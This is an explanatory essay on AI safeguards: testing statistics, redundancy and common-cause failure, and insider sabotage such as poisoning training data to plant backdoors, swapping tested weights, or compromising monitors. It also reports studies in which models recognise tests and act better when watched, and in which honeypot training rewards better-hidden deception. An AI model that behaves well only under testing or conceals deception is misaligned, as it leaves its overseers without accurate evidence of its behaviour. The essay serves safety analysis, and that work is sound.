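# Engineering safeguards for advanced AI: testing, redundancy and protection against sabotage by insiders

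## The three safeguards and where they apply in building an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A fault in one can affect many people at once. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

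AI developers can borrow three safeguards from older hazardous industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals. These industries test equipment before they rely on it. They install more than one protection in case one fails, which engineers call redundancy. They also limit what any single member of staff can do to the plant, because an employee with access and a grudge, whom engineers call an insider, can get past most of the other defences.

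### How developers make a frontier model, and what can go wrong

A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Bengio and colleagues divide model development into stages, though in practice the stages overlap and developers return to earlier ones.

Building a model starts with gathering text, images and code from across the internet. Developers remove duplicates and filter out material they don't want the model to learn. A bug in the filter could accidentally let through instructions for something dangerous without anyone noticing. Someone on the data team could do worse on purpose. They could use their knowledge of the filter to write documents that pass it and teach the model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Outsiders can try the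 same thing by posting poisoned text in public, but they can't control whether it survives the filter. *AI Integrity*, a study of tampering by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls the outsider's method "spray and pray".

Pre-training comes next. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights over billions or trillions of examples. A coding mistake can corrupt part of the run without stopping it. An insider could alter the weights directly, but Banerjee and Aarne think this is a poor choice for a saboteur because developers save snapshots throughout and log the model's error at each one, so crude damage shows up as a sudden jump. They find it quite plausible that someone would plant bugs in the training software to slow the work down, and such bugs look much like accidental ones.

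Pre-training produces a base model, which developers then train on worked examples. Next, they reward good outputs, using either human preferences or an automatic check that an answer is correct. The typical accident at this stage is a reward that measures slightly the wrong thing. If the check on a piece of code runs only five cases, training will favour code that passes those five, whether or not it works on others. This may also be the best stage for an insider to sabotage the model. Most of the data is private, so poisoning it usually takes inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet it less carefully than data from the open internet.

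Evaluation is the structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do. Bengio and colleagues do not list it as a separate stage, because developers alternate between refining the model and testing it until the results satisfy them. Developers could accidentally get a misleadingly good result. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. An insider could deliberately produce a misleadingly good result by copying the test questions into the training data.

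The company then starts using the model in its own work. Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before the public sees them. Much of that work is programming, so a model could accidentally write a subtle fault into the software that will train its successor. An insider at this stage could switch off the logs that let colleagues see what the model has been doing.

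For release, developers combine the model with other parts, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers, and offer it through a website or a programming interface. Some publish the weights for anyone to download. A team might connect the filter to one product and forget another. An insider might swap the tested weights for a poisoned set at the last moment, so that the test results, though accurate, would describe a model that isn't in use. To guard against this, Banerjee and Aarne propose that the developer cryptographically sign a checksum at each stage. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Updates after release raise many of the same problems on a smaller scale.

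### The basic terms

An ordinary house with a smoke alarm will do for most of the vocabulary.

Testing means trying something out before relying on it. Pressing the test button on the smoke alarm shows that the horn and battery work, but not that smoke from the cellar would reach the sensor in time. AI evaluations have a similar gap between what they test and what an emergency would require. In nuclear power, test results are one part of a safety case, which the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines as the collected arguments and evidence that a plant, or an activity at it, is safe.

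Redundancy means having more than one component or safeguard able to do the same protective job, as with a second alarm in the hall. Nuclear designers work to a "single failure criterion", under which a system must still perform its task after any single failure, and they usually meet it by providing two or more independent systems. A spare tyre is also redundancy, but it can sit flat in the boot for years without anyone noticing. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, uses this example to distinguish hidden failures from evident ones, such as a flat tyre on the road, which a driver notices almost at once.

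Defence in depth means arranging several *different* safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. In the house these might be an alarm, a fire extinguisher and a heavy kitchen door. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) applies to AI the US nuclear regulator's version, in which "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The IAEA's safety principles, extracted in teaching slides from the physics institute ICTP, also require each level of defence to be effective independently of the others.

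Ee and colleagues describe an accident that shows why. On 23 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, and the last, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented the detonation. One can count this as a success for layered protection, since the fourth layer worked, but a single accident had removed the other three.

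Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines it as the failure of several items from a single cause when they would otherwise be considered independent, and notes that this possibility makes redundancy less effective. Two smoke alarms on the same fuse are an example. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* also lists miscalibration and improper maintenance as causes, where one technician makes the same mistake on every unit. One defence is diversity, which the *Glossary of terms* from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, describes as using systems with different attributes for the same function. An example is pairing a mains alarm with a battery alarm. Two AI monitors built from the same underlying model may be prone to common-cause failure, like the alarms on one fuse.

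An insider is a person with authorised access who could misuse it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a broader definition. In its *Defining Insider Threats*, an insider is anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge, including contractors and repair staff, and the threat includes carelessness and honest mistakes. Someone who carelessly disables a safeguard is therefore an insider threat, but not a saboteur. CISA has since added material on AI to its insider threat guidance, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

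A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action. Some bank deposit boxes work this way, with one key for the customer and another for the bank. At an AI company, the system might block an engineer's change to the training data until a colleague approves it. The rule fails if the colleague is in on the plan or approves the change without looking at it.

### Safety, security and where sabotage falls

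Safety is protection against accidents, and security is protection against an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) explains the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line, along with a checksum computed from it. Bob recomputes the checksum from what arrives, and if the two don't match, he knows that noise has changed something. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who intercepts the message, alters it and computes a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice has to compute the code from both the message and a secret key that she shares only with Bob. The checksum on a model's weights needs a signature for the same reason. The paper does not take the example further, but if Eve works in Bob's office and has the key, the cryptography fails as well.

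*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clarifying Chinese technical terms, gives a more compact version from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety means that the system does not harm its environment, and security means that threats in the environment do not harm the system. Usage varies, and Lin and colleagues point out that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use of AI under "safety".

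Sabotage is a problem of both safety and security. An adversary causes it, but the harm to people comes from a malfunctioning system. A reactor with a broken cooling pump overheats whether the pump failed by accident or someone broke it. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes accidents from intentional acts such as sabotage and theft, but classes them all as "incidents". An organisation that gives safety to one department and security to another may find that neither looks for sabotage. Safety engineers tend to plan for accidental faults, while a saboteur picks a fault that the tests will miss. Security staff may be watching for outsiders when the saboteur is an insider. Safety features can even help an attacker. The Chinese terminology paper gives the example of emergency maintenance passwords.

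The same insider could also use their access to steal or leak information, but CISA lists theft, espionage and unauthorised disclosure separately from sabotage. Someone who steals a model copies its weights and leaves the original working as before. A leaker passes information to a journalist, a rival or the public. A saboteur changes the system and may take nothing. In information security terms, stealing and leaking breach *confidentiality*, whereas a hidden change to a model breaches its *integrity*.

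This matters because theft and sabotage need different controls. A limit on how much data can leave the company's network slows down a thief, because the weights are a very large file, but it doesn't stop an engineer from editing training data in place. Work on protecting AI has so far focused more on theft. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote a framework for securing model weights and has since extended it to cover algorithmic secrets (RAND, 2026). Banerjee and Aarne complain that there is no equivalent framework for integrity.

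Older definitions of sabotage also fit AI badly. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from INSA, a US intelligence and national security association, describes it as destroying property to harm one's own organisation. An engineer who trains a model to favour a foreign government destroys no property. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, calls such a model "secretly loyal", meaning that it advances the interests of a particular actor, who may be an executive of the company itself, without operators, auditors or users knowing. So for AI, sabotage has to mean either deliberate damage to a system or a deliberate hidden change in how it behaves. Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" only for damage to a model's capabilities and call hidden changes in its behaviour "subversion".

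### Why each safeguard needs the others

Testing finds faults before they can hurt anyone, but no test covers everything that users will ask of a general-purpose model. If testers miss a dangerous behaviour, a redundant safeguard such as a filter or a monitor may still catch it. Redundancy also depends on testing, because a backup can fail without anyone noticing. If a monitor never raises an alarm, the model may be behaving well or the monitor may be broken, and nobody can tell which until someone deliberately feeds it a bad case.

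Both safeguards depend on the honesty of the people who run them. Someone who writes the tests knows what they leave out and could plant a behaviour that they would miss, and someone who maintains the monitor can weaken it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* raises the worst combination, in which an attacker with access to the training pipeline compromises both the model and the monitor meant to restrain it. A single employee is then a common cause of failure for both safeguards, and a better monitor would not help much if the same employee could compromise it too. The remedy is to divide access so that nobody who can change the model can, on their own, also change the tests or the monitor.

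Insider controls also have limits. A two-person rule is a form of redundancy with people as the components, and like any redundancy it can fail for a shared reason, for instance when both people answer to the manager who wants the change. Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives in particular, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They also worry about junior engineers, who work directly with the data and the weights and attract less attention.

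### What kinds of evidence there are

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well these safeguards work, and none can replace the others. Probability theory can show how much assurance a clean test record or a second safeguard provides, but only if certain assumptions hold, such as independent failures. Experiments can check those assumptions, but only for the models and attacks that the experimenters chose. Older industries have decades of operating records on real equipment, but even these contain few of the important events. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes common-cause failures in nuclear plants as rare, and the project exists so that countries can pool their data. It is also unclear how far lessons from pumps and valves carry over to trained models. AI companies' case reports prove that a failure can happen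 but give little idea of how often, since the companies mostly decide what to publish. Written policies and laws establish what a developer has promised or is required to do. Evidence of what developers actually do has to come from outside reviewers and employees, who see only part of what happens and may be biased. Nobody has failure statistics for AI like those a refinery keeps. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes this partly to how fast developers change their models, which makes it hard for researchers to test safeguards under realistic conditions or to collect systematic data on whether they work.

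## What theory says testing can show

Suppose a developer gives a new model 3,000 test prompts and it handles every one correctly. The model may still have a rare fault that the tests missed. Probability theory puts an upper limit on how common that fault could be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one trial. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out solves

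(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

The 3,000 clean tests therefore bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. At a billion uses a day, that still allows a million failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion clean tests, equal to three days of use. Changing the confidence level makes little difference by comparison. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

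The bound means that a model with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would fail at least one of 3,000 tests at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the model's rate is below 1 in 1,000. Tests are much more likely to miss rarer faults. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance of not appearing in 3,000 tests, but at a billion uses a day it would cause 100,000 failures daily.

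### Software that lives depend on

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If a machine fails at a constant rate, T hours without a failure put a 95% upper bound of about 3/T on the hourly rate. Civil aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion hours, so showing by testing alone that a system meets it would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. The target is more reasonable than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

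Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, ran into the same problem that year. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10 copies side by side should expect to wait about 114,000 years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but the systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

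Butler and Finelli also checked whether finding and fixing bugs would shorten the testing. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 as its testers removed a few bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to those figures and extended it to the flight requirement. To meet it, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take roughly as long as the 340,000 years above, because the remaining bugs would almost never cause a failure. For the six programs in the experiment, the equivalent times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

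Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down because faults that cause frequent failures come to light first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Their own calculation uses Bayesian statistics, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it on the evidence. An observer who starts out knowing nothing and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of running another t hours without failing. A billion hours without failure would therefore give only even odds of a billion more. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants even odds of a million, has to be nearly convinced before testing that the program is that reliable.

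A good track record can supply only some of that belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again started out knowing nothing, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes that is 90%. For an AI company that has released eight models without a disaster, 90% is the chance at best, since the formula assumes that the ninth model resembles the others.

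Littlewood and Strigini concluded that there was no way to validate such extreme reliability in systems that rely on complex software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought the basic message still held, though they denied having set a fixed numerical limit. What can be shown depends on the system and the evidence. They saw one real improvement, since cheap computers had made it possible to simulate enormous numbers of tests. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is faithful and whether the "oracle", the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong, makes mistakes.

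AI developers are in the same situation. They can run thousands of copies of a model at once, which NASA couldn't do with flight computers, but they usually need another model to mark the answers.

### What the bound assumes about an AI model

The rule of three depends on several assumptions:

- the trials are a fair sample of real use
- the trials are independent of each other
- the system doesn't change
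- nobody is choosing inputs to make it fail
- the system behaves the same way when tested as in use

These are reasonable for a batch of relays on a test bench. For an AI model, all five are doubtful.

Developers typically test on prompts that researchers or other models wrote, and small differences from real prompts can matter a great deal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Developers could instead draw their tests from past conversations, but that helps only until people start using the model for something new, which is likely if it can do things the old model couldn't.

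The bound on the failure rate assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 test prompts are 30 templates with 100 variations each. If the model tends to pass or fail all variations of a template together, the developer has closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound is nearer 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000.

Testers also lose information when they judge how a model responds to a prompt from a single answer. Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 random answers to each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B,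 a difference the first test didn't show. The lowest final share was 17.9%, for Olmo-3-7B.

Some of that rise could come from errors by the oracle, in this case a model that scored the answers. If this judge wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would be expected to mark 63% of the requests as having produced harm. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge is usually more accurate than that, but even very rare marking errors matter when testers are looking for very rare failures.

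Clean trials are evidence only about the system that was tested, and developers keep changing their models. Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero with each change. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault might be. The danger seems greater with a trained model than with ordinary software. Correcting one function in a program leaves the others as they were, but further training adjusts weights that the model may use for many unrelated tasks. A popular model will go through 3 billion trials within days of release, but those trials are real use, and failures count as evidence only if someone notices them.

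Random testing doesn't account for adversaries, who choose their prompts deliberately. If only one prompt in a trillion gets past the model's training, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online for others. An insider who has planted a backdoor already knows the trigger and doesn't have to search for it.

### Models that recognise a test

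A valve behaves the same way on a test bench as in a refinery if the pressure is the same. A language model, however, may recognise that it is being tested, because it has read a great deal about AI testing and the prompt may look like a test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, a clean record shows only how it behaves in tests.

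The best-known measurement comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Across a wide set of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that awareness of a test made covert actions less frequent, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising tests. Bengio and colleagues' finding that models now recognise tests more often suggests that the problem is growing.

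Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 clean results are then evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the model recognises every test, clean results give no bound, however many there are. Developers can't easily tell how often a model recognises tests, because reading its reasoning reveals only the times when it mentions the test.

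Training can make deception harder to detect. A developer might set up a honeypot, a fake situation in which the model has a chance to deceive someone, and then train the model until it passes. The former refinery engineer writing for MIRI points out that this rewards the model for deceiving better as well as for being honest. A failure that the developer could have seen and studied may become hidden.

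### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

If nobody can run billions of tests, a few hundred may show how close the model is to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, using a method from extreme-value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels.

One method estimates a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the bad behaviour, instead of recording only whether the prompt produced that behaviour. Two prompts that both drew a refusal may differ a thousandfold in this probability. A larger deployment includes more prompts, so its riskiest prompt will tend to have a higher elicitation probability, and the method forecasts how quickly that maximum rises as deployment grows.

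Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in a roughly straight line as the score increases. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 3,000, or e^−8, and the worst of 1,000 has one of about 1 in 55, or e^−4. The tenfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of e^−2, about 1 in 7, and the worst of 100,000 will have one of e^−1, more than 1 in 3. A developer could therefore predict harmful answers before seeing any.

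The forecasts did fairly well on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, they report that 72% of forecasts were that close and that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least three and a half orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

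Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computing power to calculate but isn't quite what a developer cares about. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would produce the bad behaviour in more than half of the answers to it.

The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test set. Jones and colleagues expect billions of prompts to require only slightly more extrapolation. They also assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses.

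Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give reasons to be less optimistic. They applied the method to toxic prompts from real users, forecasting the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

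They attribute the problem partly to the curve, which may bend upwards beyond the last test result, and partly to rare kinds of prompt. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes the model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test set of a million prompts will probably contain none of these prompts, and ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about its scores on the rare ones, no formula can use the first to predict the second.

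Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the forecast line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. However, their main demonstrations are deliberately simple, and a developer would need to show that the improvement carries over to kinds of prompts that weren't used in training.

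Angell and colleagues use a more direct method. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model, sample harmful answers from it, and then correct for how much more likely that version was than the original to give them. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, which is a big saving when measuring a particular prompt but far less than the millionfold reduction needed to replace 3 billion tests with 3,000.

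### Specifications and causal models

Engineers sometimes build things that work the first time in conditions nobody could test. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to work as a physicist at an engineering company, gives the example of the Parker Solar Probe in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* His colleagues built a component for the probe that worked inside the Sun's outer atmosphere, even though they couldn't try it there beforehand.

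As Byrnes describes it, such a team starts by specifying exactly what the device must do and in what conditions. A sensor might have to report a certain quantity every few milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise, within a stated temperature range. The engineers then build a causal model, which lets them calculate the device's performance from the properties of its parts, including the chance that a part breaks. They design tests to produce many measurements that they can compare with the model's predictions. If a device passes a vibration test but shakes in a way that nobody predicted, the engineers have learned that their understanding is incomplete.

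This gets around the rule of three because the tests support a theory that also covers untested conditions. It could also supply the strong prior belief that Littlewood and Strigini say testing needs. But they doubted that it would work well for complex software. A bridge that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50, but a program that handles the inputs 50 and 100 correctly may still crash on 73.

Byrnes thinks that advanced AI lacks the specification and the causal model. He is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as a system that could found and run an innovative company by itself. Nobody could have written down in 1994 what Jeff Bezos should do each day to build Amazon, because some of the businesses Amazon later entered didn't exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it could work out for itself what to do in such cases, which is also why its behavior would be impossible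 to specify in advance.

Byrnes is replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who in 2022 called for hundreds of pages of specification, with error tolerances for different uses. An alternative is to specify only what the system must never do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable system held to the letter of a list will find loopholes, and that one which reliably followed the spirit of the rules wouldn't need a long list. He says nobody knows how to make a system comply in either case.

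A commenter on the post replied that developers already write specifications like this. Much of the safety work on systems such as ChatGPT consists of writing down how the model should respond to requests about bioweapons, medical advice or its own consciousness, and the document grows as the models improve. OpenAI's Model Spec is a published example. The correction is fair for current products, and it matters for testing because the people marking the answers can use a specification to decide what counts as a failure. A specification does less to supply the causal model. Nobody can calculate from a model's weights whether it will follow the document, so developers still have to find out by trial, with the same limits as before. The engineer writing for MIRI similarly notes that safety engineers usually have detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks.

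Another commenter suggested a lower target, such as a 99.99% success rate against one kind of attack. That would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible. Byrnes compares this to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive fast in cold rain. I think both are right, because a developer can establish a narrow claim by testing, but the claim holds only for conditions like those tested.

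British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s shows one way to work within such limits. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it required plant designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

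## What theory says redundancy can deliver

A designer who needs more reliability than testing can show may add a separate safeguard, as the British nuclear guidance required. If safeguards fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Suppose an AI developer has three layers of protection against harmful requests: a filter on what users ask, the model's own training to refuse, and a filter on its answers. Each layer misses 1 harmful request in 100. Together they miss

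0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates also reduces the testing needed, but only if the layers fail independently. By the rule of three, showing directly that the whole system misses no more than 1 in a million requests would take 3 million trials without a miss. Showing that one layer misses no more than 1 in 100 takes only 300, and three such layers, if independent, would together miss no more than 1 in a million. But testing the layers one at a time can't show whether they miss the same requests.

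### Failures with a shared cause

The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that defeat every layer at once, and the rest happen independently. If a layer fails with probability Q, then

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

With Q at 1% and β at 10%, each layer has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that something defeats them all. The chance that all three fail is therefore about

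0.001 + 0.009³ = 0.001 + 0.0000007

or roughly 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times worse than the first calculation.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The second layer is well worth adding, but a third reduces the remaining risk by only about 7%, and a fourth by less than 0.1%. No number of layers can bring the risk below βQ, so after the second layer the developer gains far more by making the layers less alike than by adding more. Cutting β from 10% to 1% would reduce the risk with three layers to about 1 in 10,000.

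The model is crude, because it leaves out causes that defeat two layers and spare the third. According to a risk-modelling handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), American plant operators have mostly moved on to more detailed versions. The regulator's own models use "alpha factors", which are the shares of failure events that knock out exactly one, two or three components. For three components, any one of which is enough, the chance of losing them all is

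(α₁Q)³ + (3/2)(α₁Q)(α₂Q) + α₃Q

The terms stand for three separate failures, a pair failing together while the other fails separately, and a single event that disables all three. If Q is 1% and the alpha factors are 95%, 3% and 2%, the total is about 1 in 4,900. The last term accounts for 97% of that, so the crude model's focus on events that disable all three is about right in this example.

Nuclear analysts can calculate alpha factors from operating records. According to the NRC handbook, the beta-factor model is still useful where such data is scarce. It is scarce for AI, so β has to be guessed, and doubling the guess roughly doubles the estimated probability that the redundant system fails.

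Analysts must also decide which components are similar enough to fail together. In 1998 the packing failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The two kinds of pump had similar packing. Two AI monitors from different companies could likewise share a weakness if the companies trained them on the same collection of known attacks.

### Why separately written programs fail together

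A shared cause of failure can be a hard problem as well as an event like the tsunami at Fukushima. Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and then taking the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why such programs would tend to fail together even if the teams never spoke to each other.

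Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to the specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them that get it wrong. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that come up in use, this gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate doesn't make failures independent, because independence depends on how much the difficulty varies between inputs.

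The same reasoning applies to the three layers. Suppose all three always catch the same 98% of harmful requests, and each independently misses half of the other 2%. Each layer alone then misses 1 harmful request in 100, while all three together miss an eighth of that 2%, or 1 in 400. A fourth layer of the same kind would make it 1 in 800. Extra layers keep helping here, unlike in the beta-factor model, but each one only halves the risk. If some requests would fool any filter that anyone is likely to build, more filters won't stop them.

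Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which the average program fails on 1 input in 5,000. On about 99% of the inputs, no program fails, and on the hardest ones, a tenth of the programs do. If failures were independent, five programs voting would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because difficulty varies, five programs fail only about a hundred times less often than one, and it takes 17 to get below one failure in a billion. Eckhardt and Lee invented these numbers because nobody had measured how difficulty varied. Later experiments have measured how often programs and AI models fail together.

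Voting can even make a system less reliable. If 60% of programs get an input wrong, a single program has a 40% chance of being right, but a majority vote among three has only a 35% chance. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the best number of programs was seven. Safeguards that can each block a request without a vote don't have this problem, although each one adds false alarms.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, developed a more hopeful version of the model, in which teams write programs using deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so joint failures become less common. In theory, they can be even rarer than if the programs failed independently. For example, if one filter fails only on requests in rare languages and another only on very long ones, and each catches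 whatever the other misses, nothing gets past both. However, it is hard to know in advance that the methods differ in this way.

### Sagan's case against adding safeguards

An extra safeguard can also do harm. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) makes this case about US nuclear sites, where many people wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan gives three reasons why more guards might reduce security.

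An added part may itself cause the whole system to fail. Sagan, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, gives the example of a jumbo jet, where an extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop but can also catch fire and destroy it. He assumes that 40% of engine failures take out all the other engines. If each engine fails once in 1,000 flights and any one can keep the plane up, a plane with one engine is lost once in 1,000 flights. With two engines, the rate drops to about 0.8 per 1,000, because 60% of failures leave the other engine running. With three, it rises to 1.2, which is worse than with one, because there are more engines that can destroy the plane. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis in choosing two engines for its 777.

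Each added guard could be an insider, just as each added engine could catch fire. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly working for the attackers, a force of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one who does. An AI company faces the same trade-off when it adds a monitoring system that can read every conversation or halt any training run, because the system may catch sabotage but also gives its administrators a new way to commit it.

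Unlike spare pumps, people may also work less hard when they know that others are on duty. Sagan calls this social shirking. For example, a reviewer of training code might approve a change after a quick look because an automated test will run later, while the author of the test assumes that a reviewer has read the code carefully.

Finally, people may offset the added safety by taking more risk. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened and weakened both rubber O-rings in a booster joint. The rings were supposed to back each other up. Managers at Thiokol, the contractor, had at first supported postponing the launch, but all four senior managers changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring.

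Sagan's reading of the accident is disputed. The official inquiry stressed pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed an engineering culture that had come to accept known risks. The backup ring could have made the decision to launch easier without being the main reason for it. Still, an AI company could plausibly release a more dangerous model because it has a filter, and then find that the filter fails on the same requests as the model.

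### The defence of redundancy

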